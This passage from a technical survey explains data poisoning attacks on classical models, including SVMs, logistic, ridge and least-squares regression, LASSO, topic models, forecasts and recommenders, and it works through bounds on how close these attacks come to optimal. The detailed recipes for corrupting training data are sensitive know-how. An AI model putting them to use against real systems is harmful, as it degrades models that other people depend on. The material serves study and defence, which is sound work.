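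Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, illustrate how much a teacher gains by choosing the examples. Suppose a learner must find a threshold between 0 and 1, above which the label is positive. To locate it within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose which points to have labelled. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, one just below it and one just above. A teacher can also use two examples to teach any flat boundary, in any number of dimensions, to a hard-margin SVM, which permits no margin violations. The teacher places one point on each side so that the boundary bisects the line between them at a right angle.

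Someone who controls the entire training set can therefore produce such a model with very little data. A poisoner's task is usually harder, because the existing clean data pull the model towards the honest solution. Zhu and colleagues treat poisoning as the special case in which the teacher starts from existing data and is penalised for each departure from them. They also distinguish an honest teacher, who must label every example as the target model would, from a lying teacher, who may attach any label, as a poisoner who controls labels can.

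The teacher has to choose examples to suit the learner. To teach the line y = θ*x to ordinary least squares, one example on the line is enough. Ridge regression, which adds the penalty λθ², would learn too small a slope from that example, so the teacher has to raise y by λθ*/x. Zhu and colleagues point out that a teacher who is unsure of λ cannot teach θ* exactly with any finite training set. The same limit applies to an attacker who wants a ridge regression to learn exact parameters, though many attackers would settle for approximate ones.

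### Logistic regression

Logistic regression satisfies all the conditions, because its loss is smooth and its regulariser makes the Hessian invertible. The training objective is

L = Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢhᵢ)) + (λ/2)w·w, with hᵢ = w·xᵢ + b

Let pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−yᵢhᵢ)), which is the probability the model gives to the label that point i carries. Setting the derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives

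λw − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ = 0

Each training point pulls on w with strength 1 − pᵢ, so points that the model already predicts with confidence hardly pull at all. Without the bias, which would only lengthen the formulas, the Hessian and the push from moving point i are

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

∂G/∂xᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢwᵀ − (1 − pᵢ)yᵢI

and the general formula becomes

∂w/∂xᵢ = H⁻¹[(1 − pᵢ)yᵢI − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢwᵀ]

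The two terms in the bracket can work against each other. Moving a correctly classified point away from the boundary gives its pull more leverage (the first term), but it also raises the model's confidence in its classification of the point, which weakens the pull (the second term).

For the two clean points of the toy data, at x = 1 and x = −1 with λ = 1, training gives w ≈ 0.675 and p ≈ 0.663. At x = 1, the first term is 0.337, the second is 0.151 and H is 1.447, so w rises at a rate of 0.129 as that point moves outwards. The derivative therefore predicts that moving the point to 1.1 will raise w by 0.0129, and retraining raises it by 0.0117. The derivative is accurate for small moves but less so for larger ones. With a single feature and no bias, the second term exceeds the first once yᵢhᵢ is above about 1.28, and moving the point further out then reduces w.

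Mei and Zhu tested this attack on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the frequencies of 57 words and characters. Their hypothetical attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which helps identify spam. To find a target w*, they set the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and trained on the result. This altered data set is itself a successful attack, with an effort of 390. The gradient method reduced the attacker's risk to zero with an effort of 232, about 40 percent less. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer helped to separate them.

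The experiment gives the attacker powers that no spammer has. The attacker could edit the features of every training email, including other people's legitimate mail, and could set each feature to any real value, even a negative word frequency. The result shows that the calculation can find a way to reach the same model with less change to the data, but it is little evidence of how much a spammer with a few accounts could achieve.

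### The support vector machine and its fixed dual variables

The SVM case needs more care. A linear SVM has weights w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the derivative that Mei and Zhu print for a support vector is

∂w/∂xᵢ = αᵢyᵢI

with zero for all other points. This treats the dual variables as constants. But moving a training point generally changes the dual variables of the margin support vectors, as the derivation of the 2012 attack showed. For one coordinate u of the point xᵢ, the complete derivative is

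∂w/∂u = αᵢyᵢe + Σₛ (∂αₛ/∂u)yₛxₛ

where e is the unit vector along that coordinate and the sum runs over the margin support vectors. The printed formula keeps only the first term.

A four-point example shows how much this can matter. It has one feature and C = 2, with points at −1 and 0.5 labelled −1, and points at 1 and −0.5 labelled +1. The SVM learns w = 1 and b = 0. The outer two points lie on the margin, and the inner two are error support vectors with α = 2. If the attacker moves the point at 0.5 to 0.6, w should fall by 2 × 0.1, to 0.8, according to the printed formula. But w stays at 1, because the dual variables of the outer points each rise from 1.5 to 1.6 and cancel the change.

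The formula can even have the wrong sign. In the one-dimensional example, once the attack point reaches the margin, w rises at the rate 1/c² as the point moves outwards, but the printed derivative is −(2c + 1)/c². The formula is correct only where the other dual variables do not respond, as when all three points in that example are error support vectors.

Mei and Zhu also describe this particular SVM attack as convex. It would be if the dual variables were constants, because w would then depend linearly on the features. But the dual variables can change when the SVM is retrained on the altered data, so the attack need not be convex. Suppose the attacker in the four-point example wants w* = 0 and moves the inner two points outwards together. The weight w stays at 1 until the points reach ±0.75 and then falls, so the attacker's risk is flat at first and then drops. A convex function cannot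 have this shape. Adding a quadratic effort term does not remove the corner where the drop begins, so the full objective is not convex either.

The measured results are valid despite the missing term, because the attack retrains the SVM after each step and reports the weights that the SVM learns from the poisoned data. But each step can go in the wrong direction, and the search can stop at a data set that a correct gradient would still improve. Mei and Zhu call the result the optimal attack, but their measurements don't show that it is optimal.

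The SVM experiment used the 1,600 wines, labelled good or bad by whether their quality score passed a threshold. The attacker wanted alcohol content to seem like the only feature that mattered. Mei and Zhu found a target w* by relabelling each wine according to whether its alcohol content was above average and training an SVM on those labels. They compared their gradient method with a naive attack, which moves every wine to the nearest point where the target weights give it no hinge loss. Both brought the attacker's risk to zero, but the gradient method took an effort of 370, against 515 for the naive attack. The gradient method mostly changed the alcohol feature.

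### One large change or many small ones

For ordinary least squares, the attacker can skip the descent because the fitted line has an explicit formula. Suppose five observations have x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and y = 10, 9, 8, 7, 6. The line through them has slope −1. The attacker wants to make the slope zero by adding an amount δᵢ to each response yᵢ.

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the responses, Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ, with weights

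aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the mean of the x values. Here a = (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2). Responses at the ends of the range have the most leverage, and the one in the middle has none. The attacker has to raise the slope by 1, so the changes must satisfy Σᵢ aᵢδᵢ = 1.

If the effort is Σδᵢ², each further unit of change to the same response adds more effort than the last, so the attacker minimises effort by spreading the changes across the points in proportion to their leverage. The attack that takes the least effort is a/(a·a), which is δ = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). It makes all five responses equal 8.

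If the effort is Σ|δᵢ|, the tenth unit of change to a response adds as much effort as the first. The attacker then has no reason to spread the changes, and puts them all where a unit moves the slope most. Adding 5 to the last response is enough, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. The responses become 10, 9, 8, 7, 11, and the fitted line is flat at height 9. Subtracting 5 from the first response takes the same effort, as does any split of the 5 units between the two ends. A third attacker might try to keep the largest single change small, and would alter four of the responses by 5/3 each.

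| Changes δ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) | **10** | 6 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) | 25 | **5** | 5 |
| (−5/3, −5/3, 0, 5/3, 5/3) | 11.1 | 6.7 | **1.7** |

Each attack makes the smallest change by one measure (in bold) but not by the other two. "Least change" therefore has no meaning without a norm, and the choice of norm should reflect what the defender can see. A defender who checks for outliers will spot one large change more easily than many small ones, while a defender who compares records with their originals will spot many small changes more easily.

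Mei and Zhu ran both versions of the attack on the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The 101 observations have a slope of −0.1 days a year, a warming trend that the imaginary attacker wanted to hide. With squared effort, the attack tilted the whole series around its middle, while with absolute effort it changed only the last year, by a large amount.

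The least-squares formula gives the size of the changes. With a slope of exactly −0.1, the squared-effort attack changes no year by more than 5 days, but its changes total 255 days. The absolute-effort attack adds about 172 days of ice to the year 2000. That is less change in total, but anyone who plotted the data would notice it.

### Slips in the printed equations

Anyone who implements these attacks from the 2015 conference paper should correct several small errors. None of them affects the idea behind the method.

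| Equation | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Update of the data | Adds the gradient | Subtracts it, because the attacker minimises |
| General gradient of the attacker's objective | Only the effect through the model | Also the direct derivative of the effort, which the SVM and logistic cases do include |
| SVM optimality condition | αᵢ outside the sum over i | αᵢ inside the sum |
| SVM derivative, test for a support vector | 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 0 | 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 0 |
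| Logistic regression, optimality | Conditions for w only | Also Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ = 0, for the bias |
| Logistic regression, Hessian | The weight on effort along the diagonal | The regularisation constant |
| Least squares, vector a | One entry per parameter | One entry per training point |
| Lake Mendota, goal | Slope ≤ 0 | Slope ≥ 0 |

### Mei and Zhu's remarks on defence

Mei and Zhu left defences for later work but discussed two ideas. They rejected one, robust learning, which trains a model on clean data and prepares it for inputs that are corrupted later. After a poisoning attack, the training data are already corrupt. A robust learner would then guard against further corruption and would probably produce a needlessly blunt model.

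They suggested working out what an optimal attack would change and having analysts inspect those parts of the data. In the lake example with absolute effort, analysts would look at the most extreme years. In the other experiments, they might notice unusually high counts of "credit" in legitimate mail or unusually strong wines among the good ones.

This advice depends on guessing how the attacker measures effort. In the five-point example, the squared-effort attack leaves the five responses exactly on a flat line, so an analyst who looked for points far from the fit would find none. The advice works better against an attacker who minimises total change without considering how the changes will look. Many early attacks had this weakness. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) found that common data filters defeated the existing attacks they tested, none of which was built to evade such filters.

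### Feature selection, topic models and forecasts

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, applied the same recipe to three linear methods that choose or rank features as they train. The best known is LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. The other two are ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. The attacker differentiates the KKT conditions as before, but repeatedly adjusts the added points in turn instead of fixing each one permanently, as in the 2012 attack.

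The absolute value in LASSO's penalty has a corner at zero, so Xiao and colleagues held the penalty's slope fixed. As printed, their linear system lets zero weights become nonzero, whereas a small enough change in the data normally leaves them at zero. As with Mei and Zhu's SVM, this mismatch affects the direction of the search more than the measured damage.

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files, trained on 300 files that were each described by 114 keyword counts. When poison made up 20 percent of the training set, LASSO's error rose from 2 to 20 percent. With less than 5 percent poison, LASSO already chose features almost at random. An attacker who had only surrogate data from the same source did about as well as one who had the real training set. Ridge regression held up somewhat better, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features, as Xiao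 and colleagues tentatively suggest. LASSO selected features most strictly and was the easiest to manipulate, even though feature selection is often used to make a model simpler and more stable.

This approach does not need labelled data either. Latent Dirichlet allocation sorts the words of a document collection into topics without using topic labels. In *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Mei and Zhu (2015) asked how an attacker could make chosen topics appear while changing the collection as little as possible. They again wrote the attack as a bilevel problem and followed the implicit gradient. The attacks moved the topics towards the attacker's choice, though the attack method guarantees only a local optimum.

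Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, kept the balance of risk and effort but had the attacker alter the inputs to a finished model instead of its training data. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of the last few. With weights 0.5 and −0.6, values of 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday give a forecast of 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 for Wednesday. The attacker changes the recent values but not the weights, so despite the paper's title, the attack is closer to evasion than to training-data poisoning.

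This problem is also easier because, with fixed weights, the forecasts depend linearly on the altered values, so standard convex optimisation finds the best attack exactly. In one test, Alfeld and colleagues forecast US natural gas prices ten steps ahead. The attacker could raise past prices by a limited total amount but not lower them. An attacker who wanted two price spikes came very close to the best achievable forecast, while one who wanted two dips largely missed the first. Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, later let the attacker act repeatedly as the series unfolds and used control theory to plan the changes.

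## How close do these attacks come to the best possible one?

A gradient attack stops when no small change to the poison increases the damage. Judging how good the result is also requires an upper bound on the damage that any attack within the budget can do. In optimisation, this upper bound is called the dual bound, the damage done by the best attack found is the primal bound, and the difference between them is the optimality gap.

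### Convex training, non-convex attack

A convex training problem is easy for the learner because the data are fixed and only the parameters vary. The attacker varies the data, and the learner's optimality conditions contain products of features and parameters, such as w·x, so a poison point halfway between two others need not produce a model halfway between theirs. Raising a convex loss is also hard for the attacker because a convex function can have a separate local maximum at each corner of the allowed region.

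The squared-loss example from the introduction has a good and a bad local maximum if the attack point can lie anywhere between −10 and 10. An attack point at c gives w = (2 − c)/(3 + c²), and the loss on the two clean points is (1 − w)².

| Attack point c | w | Clean loss | |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.117 | 0.78 | local maximum, at the edge |
| −0.65 | 0.774 | 0.05 | minimum |
| 4.65 | −0.108 | 1.23 | global maximum |

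An attacker who follows the slope from c = −1 ends at the left edge, where the model still classifies both clean points correctly. Starting from c = 0 instead leads to c = 4.65, where the model misclassifies both.

An upper bound is easy to derive here. The model w = 0 has a loss of ½ on each of the three points, wherever the attack point lies, so the minimum of the training objective is never above 1.5. The clean loss is one part of that objective and the other parts cannot be negative, so no attack can push the clean loss above 1.5, and a defender can use this bound as a certificate. The best attack is at most 22 percent better than the one at 4.65 and at most 92 percent better than the one at the left edge, so an attacker at the left edge has a reason to keep looking.

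Global solvers improve both the best attack found and the upper bound on the damage any attack can do. They divide the allowed region into boxes, compute an upper bound for each box from an easier convex problem, and discard every box whose bound is below the damage done by the best attack found so far. This method, called spatial branch-and-bound, proves an attack optimal when its damage equals the overall upper bound. But the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns.

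### Greedy attacks with a guarantee

For some attacks, a simple method is provably not too far from the best. In a technical report on submodular attacks, Mei and Zhu considered attackers who choose a set of items, such as labels to flip, where each item has a cost and the total must stay within a budget. The gain from a set is submodular if an item never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set inside it. Radio coverage is an example, because a new mast adds fewer homes when existing masts already reach some of those in its range. Choosing the best set is NP-hard in general, but a greedy attacker can repeatedly take the item with the largest extra gain per unit of cost.

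Mei and Zhu cite a guarantee that this achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39 percent, of the best possible gain, but the rule as they print it can fall short. Suppose the budget is 10, one item uses 1 and gains 2, and another uses 10 and gains 10. The greedy attacker takes the first item, has too little budget left for the second, and ends with 20 percent of the best gain. The guarantee holds if the attacker also compares the greedy set with the best single item that fits the budget and keeps the better one.

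The first application is label flipping towards a target model h*. The gain from flipping a label is the resulting drop in the target model's loss on that point. With logistic loss, this is −y h*(x), where y is the original label, so the attacker prefers points that the target model misclassifies by a large margin. The total gain is the sum of the gains from each flip, so choosing which labels to flip is a knapsack problem, one of the easier NP-hard problems.

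The guarantee applies only to this sum of gains, so the retrained model may not be close to h*. Mei and Zhu describe the objective as "merely an encouragement toward" the target. In a test on 699 breast cancer records, the attacker wanted to reverse the sign of one feature's weight and leave the other eight unchanged. Each label flip had a random cost between 1 and 10, and the budget of 700 was enough for about 127 flips at the average cost. The greedy attack moved the weight towards its target much faster than random flips did, and no other weight changed by more than 0.2.

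The second application has a guarantee about the damage itself. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training point. The attacker picks items from a pool and adds them all with a positive label. Each added item changes the predictions in a region around it, and a set of items changes the predictions in exactly the union of those regions, just as masts cover homes. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, adding 40 images, less than 1 percent of the training data, changed about 4 percent of the predictions on the validation set. All 40 were 7s labelled as 1s. They were spread across the range of 7s, because an added 7 changes few predictions if few inputs are near it or if many correctly labelled 7s surround it.

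### How few points can reach a chosen model?

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, avoided local optima in a different way. Their attacker first fixes a target model θ* and then adds points one at a time:

1. Train a model θ on the clean data and the poison added so far.
2. Find the point (x, y) at which the loss of θ exceeds the loss of θ* by the most.
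3. Add that point to the training data and repeat.

Each new point is thus the one that most favours the target over the current model. To prove convergence, Suya and colleagues treat the added points as rounds of online learning, in which a learner updates its model after every example. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. After T points, the largest remaining difference in loss between the learned model and the target is at most

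ε = (regret + L(θ*) − L(θ₀))/(γT)

where L is the loss on the clean data, θ₀ is the model learned from them, and γ is a constant that depends on the target. For a convex loss with a suitable regulariser, regret grows only like log T, so ε shrinks to zero. The target must be attainable, meaning that some training set would produce it. A target with a low loss on the clean data is easier to reach.

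Suya and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of points. If θ* is to win, its training objective on clean and poisoned data together must be no higher than that of any rival θ. On the clean data alone the rival may be ahead, and each poison point can reduce its lead only by a limited amount. Writing J for the training objective on the clean data, the number of poison points n must satisfy

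n ≥ (J(θ*) − J(θ))/max[loss(θ; x, y) − loss(θ*; x, y)]

for every rival θ, where the maximum is over all points the attacker may add. (Suya and colleagues' version has extra terms because the weight of their regulariser grows with the number of training points.)

In the toy SVM, the objective on the clean points is w²/2 + 2 max(0, 1 − w), and the attacker wants w* = −1/3 but can only add points between −1 and 1. Comparing the target with the clean model, w = 1, gives a lower bound of 2.22/1.33 = 1.67 added points, so one point is not enough. Models closer to the target give higher bounds, up to 2.33, so the attacker needs at least three points. Adding two points at x = 1 and one at x = 1/3, all labelled −1, gives exactly w = −1/3, so this three-point attack is optimal.

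On real data the two numbers did not match, but in some cases they were close. The table gives results for linear SVMs on census records (Adult), handwritten 1s and 7s, and photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish). For Adult, the attacker wanted the model to misclassify everyone in one group of low earners, and the experiment used three such groups. For the other two datasets, the attacker wanted a model with a given overall error.

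| Data | Clean points | Target | Points added | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15,682 | group 1 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| | | group 2 | 2,097 | 1,831 |
| | | group 3 | 2,163 | 1,863 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 |
| | | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| | | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 10% error | 32 | 15 |
| | | 20% error | 89 | 45 |
| | | 30% error | 169 | 83 |

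On Adult, the attack used at most 16 percent more points than the minimum, but on Dogfish it used about twice the lower bound on the minimum. Suya and colleagues could not compute the bound for logistic regression, because finding the largest loss difference is a non-convex problem for that model. The attack on logistic regression still cut accuracy on the second Adult group to 0.5 percent, while an earlier model-targeted attack by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang left it at 95.8 percent with the same number of points.

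The lower bound applies only to the model that the attack actually induced. A different model might do the same damage and be reachable with fewer poisoning points. Suya and colleagues chose their target models by a rule of thumb, so even an attack that met the bound exactly might not use the fewest poisoning points needed to cause a 10 percent error.

### Poisoning without the bilevel problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether an attacker needs to solve the bilevel problem to poison a linear classifier. Their attack, Beta Poisoning, places points where the attacked class is densest and gives them the other class's label, so no flat boundary can separate the classes. To measure density at a point x, the attacker averages exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/h) over a surrogate sample of the class, where h is the sample's average pairwise distance. The attack does not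 use the training data or the model, and requires no retraining.

To save more computation, the attacker builds each poison point as a weighted sum Σβᵢxᵢ of a few examples from the attacked class and adjusts only the weights. This reduces the number of values to adjust per point from 784 to 15 for MNIST images, and from 3,072 to 30 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

Cinà and colleagues compared Beta Poisoning with the 2012 attack on SVMs and a similar gradient attack on logistic regression, with poison making up as much as 20 percent of the training set. Beta Poisoning did comparable damage, and did more when regularisation was weak (C = 100). It generated 100 points on MNIST in about 11 seconds, while the SVM attack took 123 to 168 seconds and the attack on logistic regression took 261 to 460. The largest difference in time was on CIFAR-10 with logistic regression,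 where the gradient attack took up to five hours and Beta Poisoning took less than ten seconds.

In those cases the gradient attack was not the best possible, since a method that ignored the learner did more damage. Where the two did equal damage, Cinà and colleagues had no upper bound to show how close either came to the best possible attack. Their plot of the loss for a single added point shows the best position in a corner of the box, far from the dense region where Beta Poisoning places its points.

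Beta Poisoning is also easy to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that its points lie close together near the mean of the attacked class. Two simple distance rules found every poison point on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean ones, though Gulciftci and Gursoy designed the rules specifically for this attack.

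### Exact formulations for regression

Recent work again replaces the learner's training with its KKT conditions, which makes the learner's parameters unknowns in the attack problem too. But it uses a global solver, which searches for both an attack and a proof that no better one exists.

Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* for data that include categories, such as marital status. A gradient attack cannot change a category by a small step. They represent each category as a group of 0/1 variables of which only one can be nonzero. This makes the attacker's problem non-convex with integer unknowns, while the learner's remains an unconstrained convex quadratic problem. A solver can't compute useful bounds for a product of unknowns unless both have finite ranges. The learner's parameters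 have no natural limits, so Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also derived limits for them.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt write in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that, even with those limits, the solver could prove optimality only for toy examples. For larger problems, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues used a heuristic that finds good attacks quickly but does not prove them optimal. In *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2026) studied purely numerical data. Their attacker chooses the features of the added points to maximise the mean squared error on the clean training data. The attacks did more damage than an existing benchmark method, but that comparison does not show how close they come to the best possible attack.

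### Logistic regression

Costa and colleagues studied an attacker who adds q points with fixed labels and features between 0 and 1. The attacker wants to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. The difficulty is the curve in the learner's optimality conditions. Treat the bias as the weight of a constant feature, and let tᵢ = −yᵢ w·xᵢ, so that each point's loss is the "softplus" function φ(tᵢ) = log(1 + exp(tᵢ)). With a penalty of λ‖w‖², the optimality conditions are

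2λw = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−tᵢ))

Here αᵢ is how strongly point i pulls on the model, written as 1 − pᵢ in the earlier derivation. Every training point adds one of these nonlinear equations, and any one of them makes the problem non-convex.

Costa and colleagues replace all of them with one convex inequality. The convex conjugate of softplus is

φ*(α) = α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α)

and for any t, and any α between 0 and 1,

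φ(t) + φ*(α) − αt ≥ 0

with equality only when α = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The curved equations therefore hold exactly when this expression is zero for every point. Multiplying the optimality condition for w by w itself gives Σᵢ αᵢtᵢ = −2λ‖w‖², so the sum of the expressions over all points is

Σᵢ [φ(tᵢ) + φ*(αᵢ)] + 2λ‖w‖²

This sum is convex and no longer contains products of unknowns. None of the expressions can be negative, so constraining their sum to be at most zero makes each one exactly zero. The same substitution turns the attacker's objective into a concave function, which is easy to maximise.

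For each poison point, the condition for w still contains the product αx, and both α and x are unknown. Substituting z = αx makes the condition linear. The limits 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1 become 0 ≤ zⱼ ≤ α, and dividing z by α at the end recovers the poison point. The definition of t becomes αt = −y w·z, and the products αt and w·z are the only non-convex part of the problem.

The solver encloses each product between flat surfaces, which fit more closely when the two factors have narrow ranges. Costa and colleagues get a first range for the weights by comparing the trained model with w = 0, as in the toy example. With N training points, w = 0 has a loss of N log 2, and convexity then implies that ‖w‖ is less than √(N log 2/(2λ)). The same argument gives an upper bound on the attacker's objective without a solver. Solving small convex problems then narrowed the ranges of the weights to between 18 and 67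 percent of their first width, but the α of a poison point could still be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Costa and colleagues used eight data sets, with 30 percent of each for training. To measure damage, they ran a local solver from five random starting points, kept the best attack, and averaged over five random splits of the data. To measure the gap, they ran the global solver SCIP for up to an hour on one split. For poison equal to 5 or 15 percent of the clean training set, the table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points and the smallest gap reached with any version of the problem.

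| Data set | Accuracy lost, 5% | Accuracy lost, 15% | Gap, 5% | Gap, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 7.4 | 62.0% | 70.8% |
| Smarket (stock index) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 1.5 | 17.2 | 9.0% | 23.4% |
| College (universities) | 14.4 | 18.5 | 23.1% | 26.3% |
| OJ (brand choice) | 3.5 | 7.9 | 19.9% | 28.6% |
| Banknote (forgeries) | 13.2 | 21.8 | 18.4% | 25.1% |
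| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.4 | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| Spambase (email) | 26.0 | 26.5 | 6.0% | 9.8% |

A gap of 20 percent means that the best possible attack can raise the clean training loss to at most 20 percent above the level reached by the best attack found. The gap does not limit the drop in test accuracy in the same way. On Spambase, the training loss kept rising as the attacker added more poison, but accuracy hardly changed after the first 5 percent.

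The small gap on Smarket is weak evidence of how good the attack is, because the clean model was right only 51 percent of the time and its loss was already close to the ceiling.

The solver did not prove any attack optimal in the 128 runs, but the reformulation helped. With the direct KKT version, the solver never improved on the bound that can be computed without it, and the gaps were as high as 227 percent. With the new version, it improved on that bound in all 32 combinations of data set and budget, and every gap was below 79 percent. Much of the remaining gap may come from loose upper bounds rather than weak attacks. On Ionosphere with 5 percent poison, for example, all four versions of the problem led to attacks with a loss of 52.84 or 52.85, while the upper bound stayed at 62.5. This agreement suggests that the attacks are close to optimal, but all four searches could have missed the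 same better attack.

### Changing labels to flip one prediction

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only change labels and wants one test point to receive a chosen class (*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, 2025). The attacker knows that the model will be linear but not how the learner trains it. Gupta and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of label changes needed for some linear classifier to fit every training label and give the test point the chosen class.

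They prove that deciding whether robustness is below a given number is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. The proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of a network's nodes that touches every link. Each node i becomes a training point with label −1 and a single 1, in position i. Each link becomes a training point with label +1 and 1s in the positions of its two nodes and in one extra position. The test point has a 1 only in the extra position, and the attacker wants it classified as −1.

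Suppose the classifier has no bias. The test point forces the extra weight to be negative, and every node with an unchanged label also has a negative weight. A link's score is the sum of its two node weights and the extra weight, so it can be positive only if the attacker has flipped the label of at least one of its nodes. The attacker never needs to flip a link's own label, because flipping the label of one of its nodes works just as well. The attack with the fewest flips therefore flips the labels of the nodes in a smallest vertex cover.

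The printed proof also allows a bias, which makes this argument fail. With a bias of −10, node weights of 9 and an extra weight of 0, the classifier gives every point the required label without any changes. Adding one copy of the all-zero point, labelled +1, for each node repairs the proof. The bias then can't be negative unless the attacker flips every copy, which takes at least as many flips as flipping every node.

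Gupta and colleagues cannot compute the exact minimum for large data sets, so they compute lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into parts, find the exact minimum for each part with an integer-programming solver, and add these minimums. The sum cannot exceed the true minimum because each part can use a different classifier, while a real attack must use one classifier for all of them. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the chosen label to the training data and train a classifier. If it gives the test point that label, the upper bound is the number of original training points it misclassifies, since the attacker could relabel all of them.

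On 15 data sets with 1,335 to 80,136 training points, the average upper bound ranged from about 1 percent of the training labels, for handwritten digits, to 32 percent, for loan applications. The lower bounds were much weaker, averaging less than one label on 11 of the data sets. Even in the best case, a set of texts labelled by emotion, the range was from 560 to 2,153 labels.

In the most striking example, changing two of 1,404 labels allows a linear classifier to classify a handwritten 0 as a 4, although training on the changed labels would not necessarily produce that classifier. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels their method selected and retrained, the test digits were classified as the chosen class only 17 percent of the time on average.

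The definition can also make an attack look harder than it is. It requires a classifier that fits every label, so on noisy data the count includes points that no linear classifier would get right. On the loan data, the average upper bound was 3,548 labels. A rival method, which uses influence functions and relies on knowledge of the learner, found an answer for 60 percent of the test cases and needed 42 changes on average.

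## How do fake ratings change a matrix factorisation recommender?

Anyone can open an account on a website that collects ratings, so an attacker can create fake users and choose which films or products they rate, and how highly. The recommender trains on these ratings along with everyone else's, which changes its predictions for real users. Poisoning a classifier often requires similar control over labels, which outsiders rarely have.

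### Predicting the missing ratings

A rating matrix has a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. One version of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings widely used in research, has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings, which leaves about 94 percent of the cells for the recommender to predict.

Ratings can be predicted only if they follow a pattern, and the usual assumption is that the complete matrix is close to one of low rank. In a matrix of rank one, all rows are multiples of the same row. If Ann rates three films 2, 1 and −1, and Ben gives the first film a 1, then Ben's other two ratings must be 0.5 and −0.5. With rank k, each user i has a vector uᵢ of k numbers, each item j has a vector vⱼ of k numbers, and the predicted rating is uᵢ·vⱼ. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates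 this with two factors, one of which runs from serious films to escapist ones. A film's vector includes how serious the film is, and a user's vector includes how much that user likes serious films. The learner finds the factors from the ratings alone, so they may have no clear meaning. With ten factors, the model has 26,250 unknown numbers for the small MovieLens set, whose complete matrix has 1.6 million cells.

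Matrix factorisation chooses the vectors that minimise

Σ (rᵢⱼ − uᵢ·vⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖²

where the first sum runs over the known ratings rᵢⱼ. This objective is not convex. For a single rating of 1, u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 both fit perfectly, but the point halfway between them, u = v = 0, predicts 0. With the user vectors fixed, however, finding an item's vector is an ordinary ridge regression:

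vⱼ = (λI + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ rᵢⱼuᵢ

Here i runs over the users who rated item j. Alternating minimisation computes all the item vectors this way, then all the user vectors with the item vectors fixed, and repeats until the objective stops falling. The result may be only a local minimum.

Nuclear norm minimisation avoids the product of unknowns by searching for the completed matrix X directly:

minimise Σ (rᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)² + 2λ‖X‖*

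The nuclear norm ‖X‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The singular value decomposition expresses a matrix as a weighted sum of rank-one matrices, where the singular values are the weights and the number of nonzero weights is the rank. The penalty reduces the rank by setting some singular values to zero, as LASSO's penalty does with regression weights. If no ratings are missing and the singular values are 5, 2 and 0.5, then λ = 1 gives a matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 0. The problem is convex, so the learner can find the global minimum, but doing so takes more computation than alternating minimisation.

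### Hand-made fake profiles

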